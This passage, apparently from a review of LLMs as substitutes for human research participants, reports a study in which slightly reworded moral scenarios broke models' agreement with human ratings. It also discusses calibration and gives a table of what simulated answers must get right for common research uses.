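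To test this, they took 30 short descriptions of moral and immoral behavior from earlier studies and altered their meaning by changing a few words, or sometimes a single letter. They had 374 Americans rate either the original or the changed versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Four models rated both versions ten times. The table shows average ratings for three of the pairs.

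| Behavior | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him | −2.94 | −3.90 |
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shave him | 0.48 | −3.82 |
| Campaigning to release wrongfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 | 3.86 |
| Campaigning to release rightfully convicted prisoners | −1.35 | 3.81 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats | −2.78 | −3.96 |
| Setting traps to kill rats | 1.24 | −1.59 |

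The models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 to 0.99 on the original descriptions, but at 0.46 to 0.64 on the reworded ones. The new wording moved people's average ratings by 2.20 points, compared with 0.42 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 1.18 for Llama 3.1 and 1.25 for Centaur.

The test is good evidence that a near-perfect match on published material can disappear when the material is changed slightly. It is weaker evidence about models in general. All four models are old, and current ones may well distinguish shaving from shaming. Schröder and colleagues chose descriptions whose meaning they could reverse with a small edit, so the results don't show how often models fail on ordinary new questions. Some of the new versions are strange, such as closing an elevator door before an elderly mosquito can get in. People disagreed more about the changed descriptions than the original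 ones, which suggests that some of the changed ones were hard to interpret.

Llama and Centaur also responded somewhat to the changes. Ratings of the original and changed versions correlated at 0.80 for Llama and 0.83 for Centaur, compared with 0.54 for people, but neither model's correlation differed significantly from people's after correction for multiple tests. However, a separate analysis found that the changes affected both models differently from people.

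Schröder and colleagues also cite an argument by Harding and others (2024) that if researchers have to check a simulation against human answers, they might as well use the human answers. Calibration partly answers this objection, because the human answers used for checking also improve the estimate. But the gains are only about 13 percent, so most of the information still comes from people.

The two sides disagree less about current practice than their papers' titles suggest. Schröder and colleagues accept models as tools for brainstorming, pilot testing and improving experimental materials, and Anthis and colleagues recommend them mainly for early-stage research. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* also treats models as a complement to human participants. But even in a pilot, a model may follow instructions that would confuse people, so a few human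 participants would be a better test of whether the instructions are clear.

### What each use requires

The table shows what simulated answers have to get right for common uses.

| Use | Mean | Spread | Subgroups | Individuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking products or messages | Correct order | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| Estimating average opinion | Correct value | Not needed | Correct share of each group in the panel | Not needed |
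| Choosing a sample size | Realistic size of the effect | Correct | Not needed | Not needed |
| Measuring how divided people are | Not enough | Correct | Needed to find out who disagrees | Not needed |
| Comparing groups | Correct in each group | Correct within each group | Correct differences | Not needed |
| Studying which opinions go together | Not enough | Correct | Needed if the pattern differs by group | Realistic combinations of answers |
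| Making a human survey more precise | Human answers correct it | Must follow real differences | Separate correction for each group reported | The better the predictions, the larger the gain |
| Predicting what one person will say | Not enough | Not enough | Not enough | Correct |
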